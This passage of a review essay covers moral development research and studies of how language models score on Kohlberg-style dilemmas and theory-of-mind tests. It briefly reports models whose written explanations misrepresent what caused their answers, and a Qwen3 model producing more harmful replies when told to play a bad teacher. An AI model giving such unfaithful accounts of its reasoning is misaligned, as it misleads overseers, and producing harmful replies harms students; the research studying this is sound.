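*Feeling and thinking*, a University of Alabama thesis, found that moral development contributed to people's judgments even of disgusting scenarios, where Haidt's model seems like it should do best. Participants judged the scenarios and filled in questionnaires about their moral development and their sensitivity to disgust. This is only modest evidence against Haidt, since a relationship between questionnaire answers and verdicts can't show whether people reasoned before or after reaching them.

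### Different stages for different purposes

Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton raised a different objection in 2005. They thought people make moral judgments to get things done, such as persuading someone, excusing themselves or maintaining a good working relationship. People therefore use whichever kind of reasoning suits the occasion. In Kohlberg's interview, they talk about strangers' problems with an attentive listener, which tends to bring out their most impressive arguments. A man might discuss Heinz's dilemma in terms of society's needs and then tell a colleague, "I covered for you last week, so you owe me."

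Krebs and Denton proposed replacing Kohlberg's approach with a more pragmatic one. Gibbs (2006) replied that they had raised some legitimate questions but called their proposal "at best premature". Many of Kohlberg's followers already agreed that his model was inadequate and had been improving it, and Gibbs pointed especially to James Rest's work.

*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) keeps Kohlberg's core assumptions but describes moral thinking in terms of schemas, general patterns of knowledge that people use to interpret a situation. The three schemas centre on personal interests, maintaining social norms, and postconventional ideals. As people develop, they rely more on the later schemas but keep the earlier ones. A man who says "you owe me" is therefore using the personal interests schema, which he still has, rather than returning to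 an earlier stage.

This answers Krebs and Denton by giving up much of what Kohlberg meant by a stage. If people switch between kinds of reasoning to suit the occasion, a stage is not an organised whole that replaces the previous one. The claim that cognitive development sets an upper limit on moral reasoning holds up better, because it concerns the most advanced reasoning a person can use, not the reasoning she uses every day. Choosing an argument that will work on a particular listener also takes perspective-taking. The man has to guess that his colleague will respond more readily to an appeal to a debt than to a speech about society.

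### Young offenders and the step from judgment to action

Kohlberg's interview can show that someone reasons well about stealing, but not whether he steals. Research on young offenders covers both reasoning and behaviour. *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) summarises several earlier meta-analyses, which found that young offenders' moral development is delayed, most in moral judgment and less in empathy, guilt and shame. This counts against the view that offenders understand morality as well as other people and only lack concern.

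In *Moral development and recidivism*, Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues (2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders and found that those with more mature moral development were less likely to reoffend. The correlation was 0.20 for moral cognition and 0.11 for moral emotion, so even moral cognition accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in reoffending.

The link was far stronger when offenders had to produce their own reasons (0.57) than when they chose among ready-made ones (0.16). An offender may well recognise a mature argument without being able to think of it when he needs it. But 0.57 is surprisingly high compared with the other figures, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily without further studies.

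If immature judgment helps to cause crime, teaching young offenders to reason better should make them offend less. Gibbs helped to develop one such programme, EQUIP, in which groups of young people work on moral judgment, social skills and self-serving ways of thinking, such as blaming the victim. Heynen and colleagues combined the results of controlled studies of EQUIP and other programmes. Moral judgment improved by 0.39 of a standard deviation, which would put the average participant ahead of about 65 percent of the control group, but the effect on reoffending was 0.03, which is close to zero.

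This looks like direct evidence of a gap between judgment and action, which has several plausible causes. Young people who commit serious offences often have other problems, such as trauma or poor impulse control, which discussing dilemmas is unlikely to cure. Such an offender may care that an act is wrong and still fail to stop himself. An offender can also know that an act is wrong but avoid applying that judgment to himself by saying that the victim provoked him or that he was serving a higher purpose.

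The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because eleven studies measured moral judgment and eleven measured reoffending, but only two measured both. The programmes that improved judgment might also have reduced crime, and those that failed to reduce crime might not have improved judgment. To find out, researchers would have to measure both in the same young people and see whether those whose reasoning improved most were also the least likely to reoffend.

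## What moral stage do language models score at, and what does the score measure?

Among young offenders, moral reasoning was much more closely linked to reoffending when they had to produce their own reasons than when they chose from a list. Researchers must also choose between these methods when they give Kohlberg's dilemmas to a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. On most tests, models trained in both steps, such as ChatGPT and Claude, score at or near the postconventional level, which Kohlberg found in very few adults.

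### How the Defining Issues Test works

Most of the early research used James Rest's Defining Issues Test. It presents a dilemma, such as Heinz's, and asks what the main character should do, with "can't decide" as one of the options. It then lists twelve statements, each raising a consideration that might affect the decision. The respondent rates how important each one is, then ranks the four most important. Most statements correspond to a particular Kohlberg stage, but the respondent doesn't know which.

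The usual result is the P score, which measures how much weight the respondent gives to postconventional considerations. Only the ranking counts. A Stage 5 or Stage 6 statement earns four points in first place, three in second, two in third and one in fourth. The scorer adds up the points and multiplies by ten. Suppose a woman ranks these four considerations about Heinz, which are invented:

| Rank | Consideration | Stage | Points |
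|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would people freely agree to a law that let druggists charge any price? | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Could the courts keep order if they excused thefts like this one? | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Does every person's life have the same claim to protection? | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | Wouldn't any loving husband do the same? | 3 | 0 |

Her P score for this dilemma is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. She would get 60 whether or not she thought Heinz should steal the drug, so the test keeps Kohlberg's separation between reasons and verdicts. Researchers then average her scores across the dilemmas.

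A P score measures the share of ranking points a respondent gives to postconventional considerations, not the respondent's stage. This woman gave them 60 percent of her points and gave the rest to considerations from Stages 3 and 4. A respondent who understands nothing and ranks the twelve statements at random will still average 25 if three of them are postconventional, and 33 if four are.

Some statements are deliberately meaningless. They catch respondents who pick whatever sounds good, since anyone who reads for sense should rate them low.

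*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) contrasts this format with Kohlberg's open-ended interview. The interview is more reliable for people, because they can like an argument they don't fully understand but usually can't produce one. It may lose that advantage with language models, because training makes them good at producing almost any kind of argument. A fluent Stage 5 answer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a fifteen-year-old.

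### The first scores

*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models on five of Rest's six dilemmas and on four that the researchers wrote themselves, which could not have been in the models' training data. In one of the new dilemmas, a teacher called Rajesh wants to rent a house in a strictly vegetarian neighbourhood and has to decide whether to hide that he eats meat. The researchers dropped Rest's dilemma about a doctor and a lethal dose of painkiller because most models didn't answer it, presumably due to their content filters.

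A model may favour a statement just because of its place in the list. To allow for this, the researchers used eight orders of the statements and all six orders of the three possible verdicts, which made 48 versions of each dilemma. The human figures in the table come from earlier surveys.

| Respondent | Average P score |
|---|---|
| Junior high school students | about 20 |
| GPT-3 | 29.84 |
| Senior high school students | about 30 |
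| Anyone ranking at random | 30.56 |
| College students and average adults | 40 to 46 |
| Graduate students | 53 to 63 |
| GPT-4 | 55.68 |

The other five models scored between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Tanmay and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 reasoned at the postconventional level, like a typical graduate student.

Such comparisons need care because a conventional teenager and a program that can't follow the instructions can get the same score, near the middle of the table. Senior high school students score about the same as someone ranking statements at random, though they presumably aren't ranking at random. GPT-3 often came close to doing so, since it tended to pick the first, third, fifth and seventh statements regardless of their content.

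GPT-4's scores also varied widely between dilemmas. It did very well on one about a student newspaper and poorly on Rajesh's. No model beat the random score on two of Rest's dilemmas, one about reporting an escaped prisoner who has reformed and the other about hiring a minority applicant in a prejudiced town.

Another early trial used a shorter version of the test, in which each question offers three options, one for each kind of reasoning. According to *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023), ChatGPT chose the postconventional option on 11 of 24 questions, for a score of 45.83, slightly below the undergraduate median of 50.

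### Later models on the same test

These models are now obsolete. In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave the second edition of Rest's test to four newer chatbots in August 2025, ten times each. The first two columns of scores show the weight each chatbot gave to lower-stage considerations.

| Chatbot | Personal interests (Stages 2 and 3) | Maintaining norms (Stage 4) | P score (Stages 5 and 6) |
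|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 |

On every run, the scoring rules classified the chatbot as clearly preferring postconventional considerations. Han and Chua tested no humans, but if the human score ranges from the earlier edition of the test roughly apply to the second, all four chatbots scored at or just above the level of graduate students. Claude 4.1 scored below Claude 4, so the newer version did not always score higher.

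The three scores in each row add up to 100. Unless Han and Chua rescaled them, no points went to meaningless statements, so the chatbots apparently never ranked one among their top four. That counts against the idea that they simply choose the grandest wording.

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored far lower. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports P scores of 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, both close to what random ranking would give. GPT-4 also scored lower in Chinese (49.44) than in English (55.68) in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024), which used the test in several languages.

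### When models write their own reasons

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, asked 13 models for open-ended answers to six dilemmas, which is closer to Kohlberg's own method. The models included the small Ministral 8B as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The dilemmas were about Heinz, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. The researchers posed each dilemma in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to respond as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 answers.

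| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human figure, as given by Kasat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The human column is only a rough guide. For it, Kasat and colleagues cite unspecified literature on moral development and the Moral Machine experiment, a huge online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. That survey did not score anyone's reasons by Kohlberg's stages. But Kohlberg's long-term study also found Stage 5 rare at every age, so the models clearly differ from people.

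The Stage 6 share is harder to believe, because Kohlberg found so little Stage 6 reasoning in people that he stopped scoring it. If nearly a third of the answers count as Stage 6, the judging model must be using a looser standard than his and may be responding to words such as "dignity" and "universal".

Kasat and colleagues compared three judging models and found that their average ratings were close (5.35, 5.42 and 5.47), though the judges may still have disagreed about particular answers. All three had gone through the same general kind of later training as most of the models they were judging. The researchers recommend that human scorers check the results in future.

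The paper's own figures for Stage 4 don't quite agree either. The table puts 10 percent of all answers at that stage. A more detailed breakdown shows Stage 4 answers only from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, at about 11 percent of each model's answers, which would be less than 2 percent of all answers. In both versions, the great majority of answers are at the postconventional level.

The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but even Ministral 8B averaged 5.17. The average rose from 5.20 to 5.61 when models were told to answer as a philosopher, but the difference could be due to chance. Kasat and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the models are not reasoning about the particular problem.

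Under Kohlberg's theory, that conclusion doesn't follow. He expected a person to use the same stage for every dilemma, so it would be odd to count consistency against a model when inconsistency in people counts against the theory. The models' choices also varied by dilemma. They nearly always chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, nearly always chose to follow it in the doctor dilemma, and were divided on the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas.

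Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, used human judges instead. They asked 14 models to act as a teacher and respond to 88 dilemmas from school life, such as whether to keep a student's secret when doing so would break school rules. Nine experts voted on whether each answer was preconventional, conventional or postconventional, which counted as 1, 2 or 3 points. The table shows the averages for seven models.

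| Model | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.75 | 2.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.74 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.99 | 2.84 |

Some models that look conventional in English look almost entirely postconventional in Chinese. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the cultural norms in the training text, noting that the models with the largest changes come from Chinese developers. But Qwen2.5-32B barely changed, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family both gained nearly a full point. It's hard to see how a difference in culture would affect those two models but not the one between them in size. An average of almost exactly 2 suggests that the experts placed nearly all of a model's 88 answers at the same level. Perhaps the English instructions led some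 models to give stock answers in the role of a teacher, often appealing to school policy.

DeepSeek-R1 appears in all three kinds of study. It scores little better than chance on the Defining Issues Test, and its average stage is 5.33 in the answers that Kasat and colleagues collected. Switching from English to Chinese lowers its score on the Defining Issues Test but raises its stage as a teacher from conventional to postconventional. Although the studies may have used different releases of the model, the results still disagree far too much to say what stage DeepSeek-R1 is at.

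Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, gave the Heinz and trolley dilemmas to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini, and also asked models to estimate their own Kohlberg stage. They treat these estimates as self-descriptions, not diagnoses of moral development. That seems right, because the training text is bound to include accounts of Kohlberg's theory, which make it obvious which stages are supposed to be best.

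All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released more capable ones.

### Whether the choices fit the reasons

If a model understood the principles it cites, its choices should depend on them. Kasat and colleagues found a fairly strong association between the stage of a model's reasons and the action it chose (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this mismatch moral decoupling. It was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, both trained specifically to reason.

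The difficulty is deciding which choice belongs to which stage. Kasat and colleagues treated breaking a rule as the principled act, but Kohlberg denied that a person's choice reveals their stage. For example, a doctor could tell a patient the truth, as the rule requires, out of respect for the patient's right to decide. A model that gave this reason might be scored as inconsistent even though its choice followed from that reason. A better test would identify answers whose stated reasons support the opposite choice.

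*Crocodile Tears*, a study by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu from Harvard's Ash Center, describes a different kind of mismatch. The study gave difficult ethical choices to Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models. Their answers described feeling conflicted, but their choices were sweeping and decisive. One such answer proves little, because a judge can also find a case hard and still rule firmly. But if someone is really torn, we'd expect small changes in the case to tip the decision. If such changes rarely alter a model's decision, the talk of conflict probably has little to do with the choice.

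Models can also behave very differently in ways a stage score might miss. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday ethical scenarios in which Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. None of these stage studies included Grok, so nobody knows whether its reasons would have scored lower.

Jiang and colleagues found the clearest example of a high moral score alongside bad behaviour. They tested one Qwen3 model with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the model's moral score in English from 2.68 to 2.81. In a separate test, they told the model to play a bad teacher, such as a lazy or offensive one, and reply to students' remarks. The share of harmful replies rose from 68 percent without reasoning to 89 percent with it. Reasoning seems to have made the model better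 at playing whatever role it was given, including giving principled answers as a good teacher and harmful ones as a bad teacher.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Kohlberg's scoring assumes that the reasons people give are related to how they reached their judgment. Whether this is true of a language model is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness. A model produces its explanation, like all its other text, by predicting what should come next. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation will mention what decided the answer.

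Suppose a model answers A to a question, but answers B when the question includes a hint that B is correct. If its explanation gives good arguments for B and never mentions the hint, it leaves out what changed the answer. Kasat and colleagues cite two studies of such omissions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models' step-by-step explanations could systematically misrepresent what had caused their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, although these models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kasat and colleagues also cite a group that argues such reasoning is better understood as a learned style of writing than as a record of deliberation.

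If Haidt was right that people usually look for reasons after reaching a verdict, then reasons that didn't produce the verdict don't by themselves distinguish a model from a person. But they do mean that we can't conclude from a Stage 5 explanation that a model decided on Stage 5 grounds.

Researchers should be able to check whether a stated reason led to a verdict more easily in models than in people, because they can ask a model the same question many times and change one detail. If a model says Heinz should steal the drug because any human life outweighs property, a researcher can replace his wife with a stranger. If the verdict changes, the marriage affected it, despite the stated reason. Kasat and colleagues suggest a similar test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding principle supports the wrong act. They also accept that answers alone can't establish what happens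 inside a model, and that researchers would have to examine its internal workings.

### Competence, imitation or later training

The simplest explanation of a high score is that the model reasons well about morality, but the evidence for this may show only surface competence. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of a representative sample of Americans, and above an expert ethicist's. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT, a research group on machine intelligence and normative theory, reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2, like people, judged harm done as a means to an end more severely than harm that was a side effect. The review lists these findings under "Surface Competence and Its Limits". The people who preferred GPT-4o's answers were judging the finished text, and like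 Rest's adolescents they may have favoured some arguments without fully understanding them.

A second explanation is that models reproduce the moral language in their training text. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that different models give similar answers to moral questions and suggests that this reflects the norms in that text. The Heinz dilemma is an especially poor test because textbooks print it with sample answers for every stage, arranged from lowest to highest. Neuman and colleagues warn that models may repeat learned answers to such famous dilemmas. A new dilemma like Rajesh's prevents a model from repeating a known answer, but the model can still apply a familiar style of argument.

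Kasat and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the effect comes mainly from later training. The people or models that rate answers tend to reward those that mention rights, dignity and reducing harm, and a model can learn to write this way without using those ideas to make decisions. The researchers call this moral ventriloquism. They admit that the highest stages closely resemble what the training rewards, so high scores might show only that Kohlberg and the raters like the same kind of answer.

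Their supposedly best evidence, a Qwen model trained mainly to write computer code, is weak. The model used fewer moral words than others, but its average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than that of six other models, including a general-purpose Qwen model of about the same size. GPT-3's failure in 2023 is not much better as evidence. GPT-3 had not had the later training that ChatGPT received, but it also couldn't follow the test's instructions, and Tanmay and colleagues had to simplify the questions to get usable answers.

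Two papers from 2026 suggest that pretraining has a lasting effect. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven models that had only been pretrained. In every one, it found distinct internal patterns for language about each of the five concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in a theory of morality that Haidt helped to develop. Later training altered these patterns but did not create them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what the pretraining text said about AI and then gave all the models identical later training. The models pretrained on more favourable text still behaved better than the comparison models.

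Neither paper measured moral stages, and a model that can tell talk of fairness from talk of loyalty may not reason well about either. But their results make it likely that pretraining supplies the moral ideas and language, while later training affects which of them appear in an answer. To test this, researchers could give a model the same dilemmas before and after its later training and have human scorers rate the answers without knowing which version gave them.

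Kasat and colleagues also argue that the models haven't gone through the development that normally leads to Stage 5, since even small models score there. But a small model isn't an earlier version of a large one. Researchers would have to test the same model repeatedly during training to find out whether it passes through anything like Kohlberg's stages, as Kohlberg interviewed the same boys repeatedly over twenty years.

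Gibbs's revision gives another reason to expect these results. If Stages 5 and 6 are philosophical theories that people mostly learn from books and teachers, a system trained on text should reproduce them more easily than the rest of Kohlberg's scheme. The earlier stages, in his account, grow out of dealings with other people, which a language model has never had. A Stage 6 answer about Heinz is therefore weak evidence that a model grasps the simpler ideas of fair exchange and mutual trust. A better test would be an unfamiliar quarrel between two people, in which the model has to work out what each person knows and wants before judging what would be fair.

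## Can language models take another's perspective?

Kohlberg held that people develop perspective-taking before they reach the moral stages that use it. Language models give Stage 5 answers to the Heinz dilemma, so if the same order applied to them, they should be good at perspective-taking. Most tests of this use short stories in which a character has a false belief. The strongest models usually identify the belief correctly, but they are much less reliable at using that information.

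### The argument over false-belief tasks

Kosinski (2024), in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, gave eleven models 40 new false-belief tasks. Each task included a false-belief story, three matching stories in which the character wasn't mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight stories right. A model guessing between two answers would pass about one task in 256. Two models from late 2022 and early 2023 passed 20 percent of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75 percent, about as many as six-year-old children. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues also reported high scores for GPT-4 on several kinds of theory-of-mind test.

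The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman argued in 2023 that such successes were shallow, because small changes to a story could undo them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) retells one of his examples. A person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly said that the person would believe it held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the belief would change. A child who made this mistake would seem to have learned the story without understanding how beliefs depend on what people can see. But a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may have failed partly because it didn't understand that people can see through one.

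The strongest models now have little trouble with simple stories of this kind. One experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that a mistaken person will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 put the chance that the character would look where they had left the object at about 100 percent, whatever it had been told about the true location. The older GPT-4o was inconsistent, giving 43 percent when it wasn't told where the object had gone and about 77 percent when it was. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links steadier performance to having models reason before they answer.

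### Using a belief as well as stating it

A mistaken belief usually matters because of what the person does next. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and checked by people. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked 21 models whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the can or report it. They then told the models that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, where guessing would give 50.

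| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

GPT-4o almost always answered correctly that people like Mary don't know about the problem, but it usually called their actions unreasonable. Its score of 15 percent on these judgments is too low to be the result of guessing. The model seems to have judged Mary using information about the can that she didn't have, much as the youngest children in Selman's research assumed that Holly's father shared their love of kittens.

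Thinking for longer doesn't necessarily help. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control instead of offering to help. When told to think step by step, it reasoned at some length about the danger of a bite and gave the same answer, assuming that the neighbour would know or suspect there was a snake.

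The design exaggerates the contrast between the first and last questions, though. The main character is always unaware, so the right answer is always "no" to the first question and that the act was reasonable to the last. A model that tended to answer "no" would do very well on the first and very badly on the last without considering Mary. Kosinski's control stories guard against this kind of bias. The middle question is less prone to it because it offers a choice between two actions, and GPT-5 still got more than a third of these questions wrong.

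Models predicted a character's behaviour much better when the researchers reminded them of their own earlier answer about what the character was aware of. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49.5 to 82.8 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0 to 96.9 percent. The models could evidently predict behaviour from a character's belief, but often didn't use that belief unless reminded of it.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ask whether language models lack part of the reasoning needed to take another's perspective or have it but fail to use it. They tested three small models with public weights. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised what characters knew in 99.4 percent of the SimpleToM stories but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9 percent. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2 percent, and adding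 brief training on an answered question from a related story raised it to 69.7 percent.

This favours the view that the models have more ability than they normally show. But as Saxena and colleagues point out, improvement after help doesn't prove that the models already had everything they needed. The gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, a different set of stories, it ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero.

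There is also reason for some caution about the exact figures. Gu and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on the same stories and reported 88.1 percent for awareness, 38.5 percent for behaviour and 54.6 percent for judgment, while Saxena and colleagues got 26.2 percent for judgment. The two teams probably obtained the answers in different ways, but the 28-point gap is larger than many of the differences between models.

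### Beliefs about beliefs

The children Selman studied reached Level 2 when they understood that other people were thinking about them. Researchers test language models for something similar by asking them nested questions about what one person thinks another person thinks.

A question about nested beliefs can be easier than it looks. Suppose Anna leaves the room, and Ben, Carla and Dan all watch somebody move her keys from a drawer to a shelf. Where does Ben think Carla thinks Dan thinks Anna thinks the keys are? A model could correctly answer "the drawer" by tracking only Anna's belief, since the others all saw the move and know that she missed it. The question would need all four layers only if each person had missed something different. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) finds that many supposedly higher-order questions can likewise be answered with fewer layers, so a high score on them is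 weak evidence of how many layers a model, or a person, can handle. When models get a nested question wrong, they have often retrieved evidence for a shallower chain of beliefs.

People's beliefs change as they learn things, and following a long conversation requires keeping track of those changes. DynToM, one of the tests used by Saxena and colleagues, follows characters through several connected scenes. With seven or eight answers to choose from, Llama got 19.7 percent right and a small Qwen model got 35.7 percent. GPT-oss-20B got 13.0 percent, which is about what guessing would give. Llama's score rose to 32.6 percent when it was given worked examples from the same set of scenes. All three of these small models scored lower on DynToM than on any of the other tests, with or without help, though larger models may do far better.

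In a story test, the model only observes the action. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play two games against a computer opponent. In the first, the model plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the opponent plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employer's program adapts to what the employee seems to expect. To do well over 150 rounds, a player should use past choices to predict what the employer will do, and also consider how the employer will react to the player's own choices.

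GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, which was not reliably different from the average for the 67 human players. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. All three improved when the researchers made them predict the employer's move before choosing their own, and GPT-4.1's average rose from 18.5 to 27.8, similar to the human average. In the second game, a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned according to how sophisticated its opponent was, and it outperformed the human players.

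DeepSeek and Gemini earned more when they had to predict the employer, even though DeepSeek predicted no better than chance and Gemini did worse than chance. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so having to predict may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

GPT-5's results are harder to explain away and are some of the best evidence that a current model can use another player's viewpoint. But these games test perspective-taking only as a way to gain an advantage, because no player has to consider what the opponent is owed.

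### Evidence from inside the models

A model's answers alone can't show whether it keeps track of beliefs or has picked up a shortcut, so researchers also look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), researchers recorded a model's activations while it processed false-belief stories. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether a statement was true according to each character. The probe succeeded, so the information was present before the model answered. When the researchers altered the activations, the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks changed dramatically.

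*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this work on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and notes that the alterations also affected tasks the probe had not been trained on. This is evidence that the models were not using a trick specific to one kind of story. Later studies in the survey found that these representations are more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. But the representation of a character's beliefs shifts with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording shouldn't matter, while the representation of what is true stays fairly steady. This may be why models fall back on the facts about the mouldy chips.

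*Mechanist* (2026) reports components in small models that help separate a fact from someone's mistaken belief about it. The researchers call these components belief heads. They tracked the heads as they formed during pretraining and found them in two model families.

A model can store a person's belief without understanding how beliefs lead to actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers fit one consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour, even one no human would hold, and concluded that they do not. The probing studies used other, smaller models, so the two sets of results can't simply be combined. They are compatible, however, and together they would explain why a model can say what Mary knows and then mispredict what she will do.

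### Piaget's tasks in pictures

A language model's correct written answer to Piaget's pendulum problem would prove very little, because the solution is in many textbooks. Models that process images allow a slightly better test, because researchers can show them new pictures of glasses or coins.

*Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (2024) tested five vision language models on 365 tasks about number, length, solid quantity and liquid. Some tasks showed objects in three pictures, before, during and after a change, to test whether the model understood that the change was reversible and left the amount the same. Others showed no change and tested whether the model understood quantity at all. As the title indicates, the models could recognize that an amount stayed the same without properly grasping which of two amounts is greater.

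It's hard to imagine a child in that position. A child who explains that the new glass is taller but thinner is comparing quantities, and conservation depends on that comparison. The models may have learned from text that pouring doesn't change an amount, and applied that rule to the pictures. Some of their failures may also have been visual, since a model that can't make out two rows of coins won't compare them correctly however well it reasons.

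Piaget tested visual perspective-taking by showing children three model mountains, one with snow, one with a red cross and one with a hut, and asking what somebody sitting at another side of the table could see. Children can usually do this by seven or eight. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) adapted the task, with a doll as the other observer, and paired it with a test of understanding intentions. The models were better at identifying what people wanted than what they could see. A version of the tests published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) has 241 perspective-taking items and 100 pictures of ambiguous social situations.

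This is a problem for anyone who expects models to acquire these abilities in the same order as humans. But what someone wants is often clear from a typical scene. A man kneeling by a car with a flat tyre probably wants to change the tyre, and a model can infer this without working out his line of sight. In Piaget's three mountains task, the model has to work out the view from the far side each time.

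The models in both 2024 studies are now well out of date, but *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still reports that models tend to answer from their own viewpoint. Theory of mind is also not a single skill in these systems. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that models' results differ from task to task.

### Whether perspective-taking and moral judgment go together

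*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) calls it plausible that a model able to infer people's beliefs, desires and emotions would make moral judgments closer to ours. Cases of accidental harm could test this. Suppose Anna serves a friend a cake she believes is nut-free, and the friend becomes seriously ill. A researcher could ask a model what Anna believed and how wrong she was to serve the cake, then change her belief and the outcome separately. Moran used this kind of design with autistic adults. Testing many models this way would show whether those that identify Anna's belief more accurately also judge her more fairly.

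No published study seems to do this across models, though one could easily be missed in so large a literature. The available evidence is indirect.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rate both how permissible an act was and whether the person had intended its bad result. Like people, the models tended to rate an act as less permissible when they rated the harm as intended, but the link was weaker than in people. This result compares different stories within each model, so it can't show whether the models that understand intentions best are also the best moral judges. The stories also didn't require any character to hold a mistaken belief.

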